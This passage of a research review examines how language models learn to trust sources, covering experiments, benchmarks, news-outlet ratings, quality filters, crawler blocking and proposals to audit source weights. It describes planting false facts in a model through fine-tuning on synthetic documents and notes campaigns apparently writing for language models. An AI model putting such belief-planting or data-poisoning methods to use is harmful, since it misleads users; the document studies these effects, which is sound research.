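Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage brings the gradients of reliable definitions closer to those of their questions. Training is less likely to do the same for unreliable definitions, because that would push the model towards wrong answers in the training data. To test this, they measured the gradients for new definitions before the model had trained on them. The average cosine was higher for the reliable tag, and the gradients were also larger. The squared distance between gradients did not differ, or possibly differed in the opposite direction,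 probably because the reliable tag's gradients were larger.

The team also varied the batch size, the number of examples the model processed before each update. Earlier theoretical work suggests that small batches favour parameters for which the gradients of different examples agree. As expected, the effect weakened with larger batches and nearly disappeared when each update used all the data. But accuracy also fell on every kind of question, so this result isn't conclusive. The measurements support gradient alignment as part of the mechanism but don't establish what causes it.

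### Documents that only look credible

*Believe It or Not* tested a more familiar kind of cue. The researchers planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each false fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then measured how often the model's answers matched the false fact.

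To find out whether credibility mattered, they had Claude rewrite the documents in four ways:

| Change to the documents | Effect on belief in the false fact |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions | No difference |
| Believable fictional people and institutions | No difference |
| No affiliations or other marks of credibility | No difference |
| Lay terms instead of technical language | Lower on some tests |

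The drop with lay language was clearest on a test that used highly technical language, so it may partly reflect a mismatch in vocabulary. *Believe It or Not* also reports that rewriting the documents in lay language changed them more than the other rewrites did and often made them more generic.

Other features of the documents affected belief much more. Belief in the false fact rose substantially when Claude revised a set of poor documents to agree better with a detailed account of the fact, or to support the fact more directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

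### What could reconcile the two results

The most likely explanation is that the tags had predicted which text was reliable during training, while the famous names had not. In the tag experiment, the tag predicted whether a definition would fit the answers for 2,000 people. In *Believe It or Not*, the documents in each training run all supported the same fact, so the model could not learn from them that some sources were more reliable than others. It could have learned during pretraining that famous institutions are reliable, but true and false articles both mention them. An article that quotes a Harvard professor is also different from one that Harvard published.

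Source credibility may also have had little effect on belief because the 40,000 synthetic documents agreed with each other. This is similar to having only one source on a subject, where source weights don't change the best answer. For the more plausible facts, 10,000 documents were already enough to produce high levels of belief on some tests. An effect as small as the one from the tags could easily have gone unnoticed.

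The form of the cue probably matters too. The tags always appeared in a fixed position in a very short statement, while the names were scattered through documents of about 500 tokens. Even the tags affected answers to direct questions about names only when the person's name came last in the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried the ordinary words "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first training stage. The model absorbed "is" statements better when tested with direct questions about names, but not when tested with questions about attributes such as a person's country. Since plain negation had so little influence, it isn't surprising that swapping one university for another had none.

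Some evidence that a source's record matters comes from text with natural cues. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained models on conflicting facts and found that the models favoured the version in formal text or text with fewer spelling errors. This fits the result for lay language. The preference was stronger in larger models and seemed to depend on which features predicted agreement with the majority of the data. By changing how well a feature predicted this agreement, the researchers could create new preferences and remove old ones.

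If this explanation is right, models learn which cues go with agreement in the training text rather than which sources are accurate. In the ambulance example, the 900 texts with the misconception would count against the 100 official texts that correct it. A model could still learn to trust the official pages if they agreed with the other texts on other subjects, but not if misconceptions were common there too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way. Metadata conditioning might strengthen the effect, because a web address could act as a tag, without making the model's trust in sources any more accurate.

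### The SMeL Test

Much of the other evidence about trust comes from experiments with text in the prompt. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), a media literacy benchmark, gave models pages in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan-fiction site and an unattributed conspiratorial text. GPT-4o wrote the pages about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Each page came with a web address, and the prompt included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

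The benchmark has three tasks. In "ignoring dubious sources", the only page with an answer is unreliable, and the model should answer "I don't know". In "resolving contradictions", a reliable and an unreliable page give slightly different figures, and the model should report the figure from the reliable page. In "active filtering", the model writes a summary and should leave out a fact that appears only on the unreliable page. The table gives error rates with 4chan as the unreliable source and, in the last two tasks, *Britannica* as the reliable one.

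| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring dubious sources | 90.5% | 99.5% | 37.3% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| Resolving contradictions | 18.3% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Active filtering | 45.7% | 19.7% | 6.7% | 23.7% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose *Britannica* over 4chan when they disagreed, yet it repeated 4chan's figure in 99% of cases when no other page gave one. Its trust in a source therefore depended mostly on what other sources it had. This could be a serious problem for questions about obscure subjects, where a search may find only one page.

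Ahdritz and Kleiman report that all the models could identify the better sources when asked separately. In its plan for one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro described fan fiction as creative writing and not a factual source, but it then included a grant programme that only the fan-fiction page had mentioned. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better, but larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family.

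Some of the errors are less serious than others. Gemini's error rate in active filtering rose from 7% to 57% when Reddit replaced 4chan, but the benchmark classes Reddit as potentially trustworthy. In a version with real news articles, the researchers inserted conflicting details, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into a Reuters article and one from an unreliable site. Gemini failed to give Reuters' version 24% of the time, mostly because it answered "I don't know", though it often explained that Reuters was more trustworthy. Declining to answer is still a failure to use that judgement, but a less serious one than repeating the unreliable site's version.

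### Newer models and stated reliability

More recent experiments have told models outright how reliable a source is. Suppose a question has four options and a source is right with probability r, with its errors spread evenly over the other three. Its answer should multiply the odds of the option it names by

r / [(1 − r)/3] = 3r/(1 − r)

At 90% reliability, the odds should become 27 times as high. At 25%, which is chance, they shouldn't change, and at 0% they should fall to zero.

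*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model moved substantially towards the named answer even when the source's stated reliability was 25% or 0%. Both also moved further when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%. Having an answer in the prompt evidently influenced them, whatever the prompt said about its source.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong answers from sources described as 20%, 50% or 90% reliable. Gemma's susceptibility to these answers rose from 1.3% at the lowest stated reliability to 58.6% at the highest, and Claude's rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4 changed comparatively little, and Qwen3-32B followed low- and high-reliability sources at similar rates. These figures don't show which model used the information best, because following a source described as 90% reliable can be sensible even when its answer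 is wrong. Gemma's low rate at 20% doesn't contradict the other experiment, since a model can move towards an answer without choosing it.

### News brands

Models also respond to reputations that the prompt never describes. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles and changed the name of the outlet at the top. They asked the models whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first as log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) and then as the equivalent probability of "Yes".

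| Outlet | Log-odds | Chance of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 6.32 | 99.8% |
| Reuters | 5.80 | 99.7% |
| *The Guardian* | 4.42 | 98.8% |
| BBC | 3.91 | 98.0% |
| *Daily Mail* | 1.48 | 81% |
| *Daily Mirror* | 1.06 | 74% |
| *The Sun* | −0.66 | 34% |
| *National Enquirer* | −4.59 | 1% |

The order correlated strongly (0.88) with ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, but with only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1. The model ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of their order in the ratings. Liao and Cao call the ratings contested and centred on English-language media, and treat the correlation as agreement with one professional standard. It doesn't show that the order reflects how accurate the outlets are.

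Liao and Cao then compared the influence of the outlet with that of the article. They wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one with named sources and public records and one with anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet had 1.79 times as much influence as the article. A poorly sourced article from a high-rated outlet still had log-odds of 1.58, while a well-sourced article from a low-rated outlet had log-odds of −1.00. Across seven models, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 and was above 1 in five.

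They interpret this as the brand overriding the evidence, but the question asked about the news source, so the outlet's name was relevant. When asked only whether the article cited specific sources, the model responded to the text and almost ignored the outlet. An instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet also removed 89% of the brand's override. Using such a model to check articles is still risky, because a false story under a trusted name could get a high score.

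In all seven models, the outlet's name had more influence than a named author or an authority quoted in the article, and in most of them much more. *Believe It or Not* similarly found that changing the people and institutions in the documents made no difference, although it tested what models learn from documents rather than how they judge them.

Text-only models have similar preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences for particular sources predictably affected which information they chose. These preferences were especially strong in large models and highly correlated across models. Asking several models which source to believe may therefore provide little independent evidence.

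### Why one kind of trust doesn't imply another

Ahdritz and Kleiman's results show that a model can identify a bad source and still repeat its claims. A model can also misjudge a source and act consistently on that misjudgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates these two problems by attributing altered answers to real news sites with outside reliability scores. Better information about sources would help a model that misjudges them, but not one that ignores its own correct judgement.

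A model can also learn more from a source without being able to identify it later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the model's activations as it answered a question, which tag had been used to define an alias. With the standard word order, the probes failed, even though the tag had affected how much of the definition the model learned. Asking a model which sources it trusts may therefore reveal little about which ones shaped its answers.

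A model's agreement with reliable sources doesn't show that it learned more from them. A 2023 paper from Google, *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models agreed with the verdicts of fact-checking articles. Balanced accuracy rose with model size across versions of Google's PaLM 2, from near chance to as much as 80%. But a larger model could have done better because it remembered more facts, or because the correct version was more common in its training text. The tag experiment rules out these explanations by assigning people and tags at random, so the two groups of new definitions differ systematically only in the source's record.

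## Do measures of authority track accuracy?

Nobody can check how often each of millions of websites is right when it disagrees with others, so developers use signs that are easier to observe, such as how a text reads, how professional raters score a news outlet, or how often researchers cite a paper. Dong and colleagues found that one such sign, PageRank, was almost unrelated to their estimates of accuracy. The evidence on the other signs is patchy, partly because many studies compare one sign of authority with another without checking whether the claims are accurate.

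### Text-quality filters

GPT-3's developers selected web pages with a classifier that scored how closely each page resembled text they considered good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from its published description. Their examples of high quality were 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. Their examples of low quality were 240 million words from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

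The classifier counts words and short phrases, multiplies each count by a learned weight, and adds up the results to get a total z. The quality score is

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Phrases typical of the good examples raise the score z, and phrases typical of ordinary web text lower it. The rebuilt filter sorted 91.7% of new documents correctly. But a false sentence can use the same words as a true one, so the filter could track accuracy only if accurate writers tended to write differently from inaccurate ones.

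To test whether authority tracks accuracy, the team used the filter to score 9,900 articles from news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factuality and 7,700 from outlets it rates low. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets received high scores.

A result that isn't significant can hide a real difference if the samples are small, but these were large. The test that the team used depends on D, the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that fall below any given score. For groups of n and m articles,

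p ≈ 2 exp[−2D² nm/(n + m)]

With these numbers, D is about 0.019. So wherever a developer set the cut-off, the share of articles that passed would differ by at most about two percentage points between reliable and unreliable outlets.

The labels describe outlets, and an unreliable outlet also publishes many accurate articles, so the filter might do slightly better on accuracy than the test suggests. It may also remove spam and gibberish, which the test didn't include. But it doesn't seem to help in choosing between two professional-looking news stories.

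The scores depended heavily on subject and style. Among opinion pieces in American high-school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher (out of 100) than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5. On essays from an English-language exam, the question the student was answering predicted the score far better than the examiner's grade did. School newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher.

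Newer filters learn from different examples. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training set, a language model rated half a million passages for educational value, and a smaller model then learned to predict those ratings. Nobody appears to have used this filter, or the one used for Olmo 3, to repeat the comparison of reliable and unreliable outlets.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) provides some indirect evidence about FineWeb-Edu's filter. It examines FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of FineWeb's text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share of text educational enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Both trends are possible because news is a small part of the collection. A developer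 who monitored only the educational scores would have missed the decline in reliable news.

### Ratings of news outlets

Professional raters look at an outlet's practices as well as its text. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* cover more than 35,000 sources, and the company lists AI providers among its users. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, NewsGuard scores each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether it publishes false content, corrects its errors, and separates news from opinion. Sites scoring below 60 count as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check rates factual reporting on a ten-point scale, where a higher score is worse.

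Only the first of these three NewsGuard criteria is directly about truth. The others are about good practice, which probably reduces errors but doesn't guarantee accuracy. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (2022) compares two rating organisations and finds that their criteria are similar and that both sets draw on principles of good journalism.

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly. This is good evidence that a site's rating doesn't depend much on which organisation produced it. The paper also combined the ratings into a single list of 11,520 sites.

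Agreement among the six raters is much weaker evidence that their ratings are right than it would be if they judged independently, because they use similar criteria and know the same reputations. If a newspaper with named editors and a corrections page wrongly reported that Japanese ambulances charge a fee, all six raters could still give it a high score, and their agreement would reflect correlated error.

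Combined lists can also include judgements unrelated to checking claims. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* cover 24,000 sites in more than 100 countries and draw on many existing evaluations, including a ranking of the world's top 1,000 universities by academic excellence. Science Feedback gave the maximum score to all 892 university sites it could take from this ranking. If a developer used these scores as training weights, a student's personal page on a university site would count as much as the university's published research.

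Researchers also use ratings to validate new measures. Nieman Lab describes researchers who proposed treating a politically mixed audience as a sign of quality and tested the idea against NewsGuard's ratings of 3,765 sites. This test can show only how well the measure agrees with NewsGuard.

*Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news claims, researchers say* (Fetzer, 2023) reports on a comparison of four fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, whose verdicts generally agreed. Their agreement is a better sign of accuracy than agreement among outlet raters, because fact-checkers look at the evidence for each claim.

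An outlet's number of failed fact-checks depends on how much it publishes as well as on its error rate. Suppose one outlet publishes 100,000 articles a year, of which 0.1% are false, and another publishes 1,000, of which 5% are false. If fact-checkers caught every false article, the first outlet would have 100 failures and the second 50, even though an article from the first is 50 times less likely to be false. The number also depends on which claims fact-checkers choose, and they tend to choose ones that are popular or look suspicious.

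A direct test would compare ratings with the accuracy of a random sample of each outlet's claims. No study appears to have done this for many outlets. The nearest evidence comes from a model that Chandra and colleagues trained partly on outlet ratings, but the model also used the text of each claim, so its accuracy doesn't measure the ratings alone. The ratings very likely separate established newspapers from sites that routinely invent stories, but it is unknown how much more accurate an outlet with a score of 90 is than one with a score of 70.

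### Journal prestige and citations

Science has a better test of accuracy than journalism, because researchers can repeat a study and see whether they get the same result. A failed replication is evidence against the original claim, though it doesn't prove the claim false.

In *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, Björn Brembs (2018) reviewed evidence on journals from several fields, including measures such as the quality of published molecular structures and the statistical power of experiments. He concluded that the quality of methods doesn't rise with a journal's rank and may even fall.

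Leading journals may well show this pattern because they publish more difficult and more surprising work, which is harder to get right. That explanation doesn't help a developer, who needs to know how often the claims are true. A better objection to this evidence is that Brembs mostly compared signs of good method, and a study with weak methods can still reach a true conclusion.

Citations may be an even worse guide. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, by Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021), compares citation counts for papers in three large replication projects, which covered 100 psychology studies, 18 economics experiments, and 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the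 failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting.

The samples are small, so a few famous papers could account for much of the gap. Some replications may also have failed because of the replicators' mistakes. In a 2016 comment in *Science*, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that some of the psychology replications had departed too far from the original studies. But random mistakes of this kind would hide a relation between citations and replication and wouldn't normally create a negative one. So the negative relation is still some evidence against using citations as weights, but not enough to justify penalising papers for being cited.

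The same three projects can't settle whether prestigious journals are more reliable. About 62% of the *Nature* and *Science* experiments replicated, compared with under 40% of the psychology studies. But the *Nature* and *Science* replications used samples about five times as large as the originals, which made real effects easier to detect.

Specialists seem to have information that citation counts miss. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite evidence that experts are fairly good at predicting which findings will replicate. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, collected such predictions from people and computer programs for claims in the social and behavioural sciences. Such predictions would probably make better training weights than citations, but someone has to produce them for every claim.

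All these studies compare published papers with each other. They give a developer little reason to weight *Nature* above a specialist journal, but they aren't evidence against weighting journals above anonymous forums, since none of them included forums.

### Reference works

Some comparisons of encyclopedias check individual statements. In 2005, *Nature* asked specialists to review 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per article, and 123 in *Britannica*, about three per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors.

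*Britannica* replied that many of its supposed errors were not errors, and that *Nature* had sent reviewers extracts instead of whole articles. *Nature* stood by its report. *Nature*'s error count also combines false statements with omissions, which matter less for truthfulness, and is not adjusted for article length.

In *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, Jona Kräenbring and colleagues (2014) compared Wikipedia's drug articles with standard pharmacology textbooks. They found the articles 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete. This supports using Wikipedia to confirm claims, but not to reject claims it leaves out.

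More recently, Sina Semnani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for contradictions within Wikipedia. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, they estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English edition contradict another fact there. At least one side of each contradiction must be wrong. The method can't detect errors that Wikipedia repeats consistently, so it doesn't give a total error rate.

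Wikipedia therefore has the best direct evidence of accuracy of any source discussed here, at least for science and medicine. Its articles about local politicians or small companies may be less accurate, because fewer people read and correct them.

### Grokipedia

A reference work can look like Wikipedia without having earned the same trust. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by its language model, Grok. PolitiFact reviewed some of them and found that where they differed from Wikipedia's, the new material had no references, had citations that didn't support it, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims. Many articles nevertheless carried the label "Fact-checked by Grok".

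Readers could suggest corrections, which Grok then approved or rejected. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Grok eventually submitted more than three-quarters of the suggestions itself, so it was mostly reviewing its own proposals. This process would be unlikely to correct any error that Grok made consistently.

In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in August that no Grokipedia article appeared to have changed since 24 April. They had found suggested edits that had waited more than six weeks for a decision, whereas decisions had previously taken about three minutes. Grokipedia's article on SpaceX still didn't mention that the company had gone public in June, even though several users had submitted the correction.

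They found no decisions from the previous three months among 225,496 suggested edits to 34,519 articles. Grok didn't seem to be avoiding sensitive topics, because the article on a second-division football club was as stuck as those on major politicians. Spam was also an unlikely cause, because 97% of all submissions were factual updates, and Grokipedia had previously accepted about three-quarters of these. The articles also don't seem to have been changing outside the frozen queue, because the main text was identical in about 480 articles with archived copies from before and after 24 April.

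Even the record of past edits was unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the log listed many previously accepted edits as rejected. Nine of ten early corrections to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. A developer who used the log to estimate how carefully errors in Grokipedia are corrected would be misled.

Other AI systems could still access the frozen articles. DiResta and Robertson cite a March analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. The main worry in *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) is that users of those systems may not know that an answer relies on Grokipedia, let alone that corrections to Grokipedia have stopped.

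A freeze affects some claims more than others. An article that correctly gave Marie Curie's date of birth in April is still correct, but one that correctly named a company's owner may now be wrong. A weight based on Grokipedia's accuracy in April would still be reasonable for settled history but increasingly wrong for current affairs. Developers therefore need to date their source weights and repeat the measurements behind them.

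### Reliable publishers and AI crawlers

A source can also disappear from new training data while remaining accurate. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of the site they may visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, but those run by the major AI companies generally follow it.

AI crawlers can access about 90% of "very low" factual sites but only 50% of "high-factual" outlets, according to Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI*, from the advocacy group Free Press. These figures come from a study of just over 150 websites, announced in February in PSG Consulting's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026). Two much larger studies found a similar pattern in 2025. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao's *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) counted sites that banned any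 AI crawler, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted those that banned OpenAI's.

| Study | News sites | Form of blocking | Reliable outlets that block | Unreliable outlets that block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 3,672 | Full ban on at least one of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 3,668 | Ban on OpenAI's GPTBot | 55.4% | 3.7% |
| PSG Consulting | Over 150 | Average restriction across more than two dozen crawlers | About 50% | About 10% |

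The first two studies used Media Bias/Fact Check to decide which outlets were reliable, so any mistakes in its ratings would affect both. The percentages in the first row leave out sites without a robots.txt file. Including those sites would lower the figures to about 58% and 7%, which hardly changes the gap.

The gap has grown quickly. Among reputable sites, the share that banned at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%. Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* found that 48% of leading news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI at the end of 2023, close to the January 2024 figure for reputable sites. Popularity doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because reputable and misinformation sites behaved very differently outside roughly the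 10,000 most popular websites.

An outlet's robots.txt file predicts its factual rating much better than the rebuilt GPT-3 filter did. But this is of limited use to a developer, because the sites it identifies as reliable are the ones that have asked crawlers to stay away.

Some sites also block crawlers directly, whatever their robots.txt files allow. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to block the request. For another Anthropic crawler name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The difference between reputable and misinformation sites may therefore be smaller in actual access than in robots.txt rules.

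In the ambulance example, 100 official texts are right and 900 others are wrong. Suppose that each text comes from a different site, and that the official sites block GPTBot at the rate Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for highly rated outlets and the others at the rate for low-rated outlets. About 45 official texts and 867 others would remain. Without source weights, the probability that the best-fitting model assigns to the truth would fall from 10% to 5%. With a weight of 20 on the official texts, it would fall from 69% to 51%. A developer who kept the same weights would get a less accurate model even if no source had become less accurate.

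The effect on real training data is harder to measure. Pressing Issues states that language models train disproportionately on biased and low-fact sources, but crawler permissions can't show this because companies may have collected pages before a ban, and some buy access. *Le Monde* and the *Wall Street Journal*, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers but ban others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from sites that now block Common Crawl from those pages.

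Bans therefore limit what a model can learn about recent events more than what it can learn about older ones. As with Grokipedia, a developer may end up with reliable text that is increasingly out of date.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report that strongly partisan sites make up a growing share of FineWeb, but the size of the change is uncertain because their figures vary. In one part of the paper, they report a rise from 27.7% to 31.0% between 2020 and 2025. In another, they report increases of 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing sites since 2023. They don't claim that crawler bans caused the change.

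### Imitation and manipulation

Once developers or search engines reward a sign of authority, people have a reason to fake it. A Russian campaign known as Doppelganger has published false stories on copies of the websites of *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian*. A weight tied to the exact web address would not reward such a copy, but a classifier that used only the text might. When someone buys an expired web address, the new owner's pages inherit its old links and perhaps its old rating, so a weight tied to the address can reward them even if a text classifier would not.

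A network of pro-Russian sites known as Pravda publishes millions of articles a year but has few readers, and some researchers suspect that its operators write mainly for search engines and language models. Truth discovery would be vulnerable to this volume of articles if it treated the sites as independent sources. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also worry about a loop in which models learn from misinformation sites and help produce more such text.

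A source's standing can change for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Klonick and DiResta describe how Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from an average of 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. Reddit's posts can't have become that much less accurate within a few days, so a developer who used these citations to measure reliability would have recorded a sharp drop in reliability that probably didn't happen.

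The table lists the main measures and the strength of the evidence for each.

| Measure | What researchers tested it against | Strength of the relation | Domains covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links (PageRank) | Accuracy that Dong and colleagues estimated from extracted facts | Almost none | 2,000 random websites |
| Rebuilt GPT-3 quality filter | Outlets' factuality ratings (Gururangan and colleagues) | No significant difference; a gap of about two points at most | Popular news sites |
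| Ratings of news outlets | Other experts' ratings (Lin and colleagues) | High agreement, but no check of claims | News |
| Model trained partly on outlet ratings | Fact-checked claims (Chandra and colleagues) | 71–82% accurate, with help from the text | Four collections of claims |
| University ranking | No test found | Unknown | 892 university sites |
| Journal rank | Quality of methods (Brembs) | None, or negative | Several experimental sciences |
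| Citations of papers | Replication (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy) | Negative, from small samples | Psychology, economics and other social science |
| Inclusion in Wikipedia | Specialists' reviews and textbooks | Strong: 99.7% accurate on drugs, and slightly more errors than *Britannica* in 2005 | Science and medicine |

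## How could a source-weighted objective be tested against actual accuracy?

Most studies of authority compare one measure of reputation with another, so they can't show whether weighting sources by authority would make a model more accurate. A test has to check both whether highly weighted sources make more accurate claims and whether training with the weights makes a model's answers more accurate, because neither result implies the other. Even accurate weights make no difference on a subject that only one source covers, and a model trained with inaccurate weights can still score higher on a benchmark that relies on the favoured sources.

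### Auditing the weights

A developer can check the weights without training a model, by taking a random sample of each source's claims and finding out how many are true. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals for AI tools that help people decide what to trust, outlines something similar for public figures. A program would collect their dated statements, compare factual claims with primary sources and predictions with what happened, and report a separate score for each type of claim. An audit of training weights could work like this:

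1. For each source and topic, draw pages at random from the text the model will train on, and then one claim at random from each page. Using the stored text matters because a source can delete claims that have aged badly.
2. Remove the source's name, web address and authors. Give the judges only the claim, its date and enough context to understand it.
3. Settle the claim by primary evidence, such as a law, a dataset or a court record. For the claim about Japanese ambulances, an actual bill would count, but another newspaper article wouldn't.
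4. Record every claim that the evidence can't settle, and why.
5. Plot measured accuracy against weight, with a separate line for each topic.

If sources with higher weights are more accurate, the lines will rise from left to right. A flat line for medicine would mean the developer has no reason to favour the highly weighted medical sites.

The random draw is essential. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* includes one of the few comparisons between estimated reliability and checked claims. It covers two politicians whose claims PolitiFact had checked and a breaking-news account on X whose posts the researchers checked themselves.

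| Source | Claims checked | Share true | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% |
| X account | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% |

The estimates put the three sources in the right order and missed by at most eight points. But Politician A almost certainly doesn't say something false five times out of six. PolitiFact chooses claims that seem worth checking, so its verdicts aren't a representative sample of what the politician says. The estimates also came from Google News searches, which may have returned articles about PolitiFact's verdicts, so they may have been based partly on the same verdicts they were tested against.

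### Hiding the source from the judges

Judges who know that a claim comes from a respected newspaper may check it less carefully, and the audit would then measure reputation again. Sources influence language models too. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies whether models prefer newspapers, governments or social media by giving them conflicting but equally plausible claims. Liao and Cao found that a news outlet's name usually influenced models more than the article did.

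Removing the source's name may not be enough, because a judge might recognise the writing. The simplest check is to ask the judges to guess the source. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports such a check on 60 news sites. Given only the article text, Llama 3.3 couldn't identify the sites. Half of them didn't exist when the model was released, so it had little chance of naming them. The result for the other half is more informative because those sites were well known, but all their articles were newer than the model. A model might still recognise an old article from its training text, so human judges are probably safer for old material.

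### Claims that nobody can settle

Dropping unsettled claims can overstate a source's accuracy. Suppose the judges find that 400 of a ministry's 500 claims are true and 20 are false, and can't settle the other 80 because the ministry hasn't released its data. The ministry's accuracy is 95% among the settled claims, but it could be anywhere from 80% to 96% overall. An audit should report the whole range. The width of the range would also show how much of a source's text outsiders can't check, which would help to settle the dispute over whether to penalise authorities for such claims.

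For vague claims, Forethought and *Truthful AI* both suggest a weighted average over the plausible interpretations. For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust. That may work in a reader's browser, but in an audit it would mean judging claims by their sources' reputations again, so it is safer for an audit to leave those claims unsettled.

### How many claims per source

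An audit needs a large sample to detect a modest difference between two good sources. To compare sources with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of claims needed from each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For accuracies of 90% and 95%,

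n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

Telling 70% from 90% takes only about 59 claims per source. Bad sources are therefore cheap to find, while ranking good ones is expensive.

An auditor would have to draw more than 430 claims to settle 430, because some claims can't be settled. If 29% couldn't be, as on the Japanese benchmark from Niwa and colleagues, the auditor would have to draw about 610. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, auditing one source would cost about $4,600.

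Taking several claims from the same article would increase the number of claims needed, because errors probably cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events marked as certainly false clustered in news articles, with 1.23 times as much variation between articles as chance would produce. Those labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so they are only indirect evidence about errors. If factual errors clustered equally, the test would need about 530 claims instead of 430. Drawing one claim per article avoids this problem.

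### Pooling similar sources

Nobody could check 430 claims from each of several million websites, but a developer could audit the biggest sites one by one and pool the rest into groups with similar weights and topics. The individual audits would cover much of the text, because a small share of sites supplies a large share of it. Gao and colleagues report that the top 0.2% of web addresses supplied 41.6% of DCLM, the public collection of web text they trained on.

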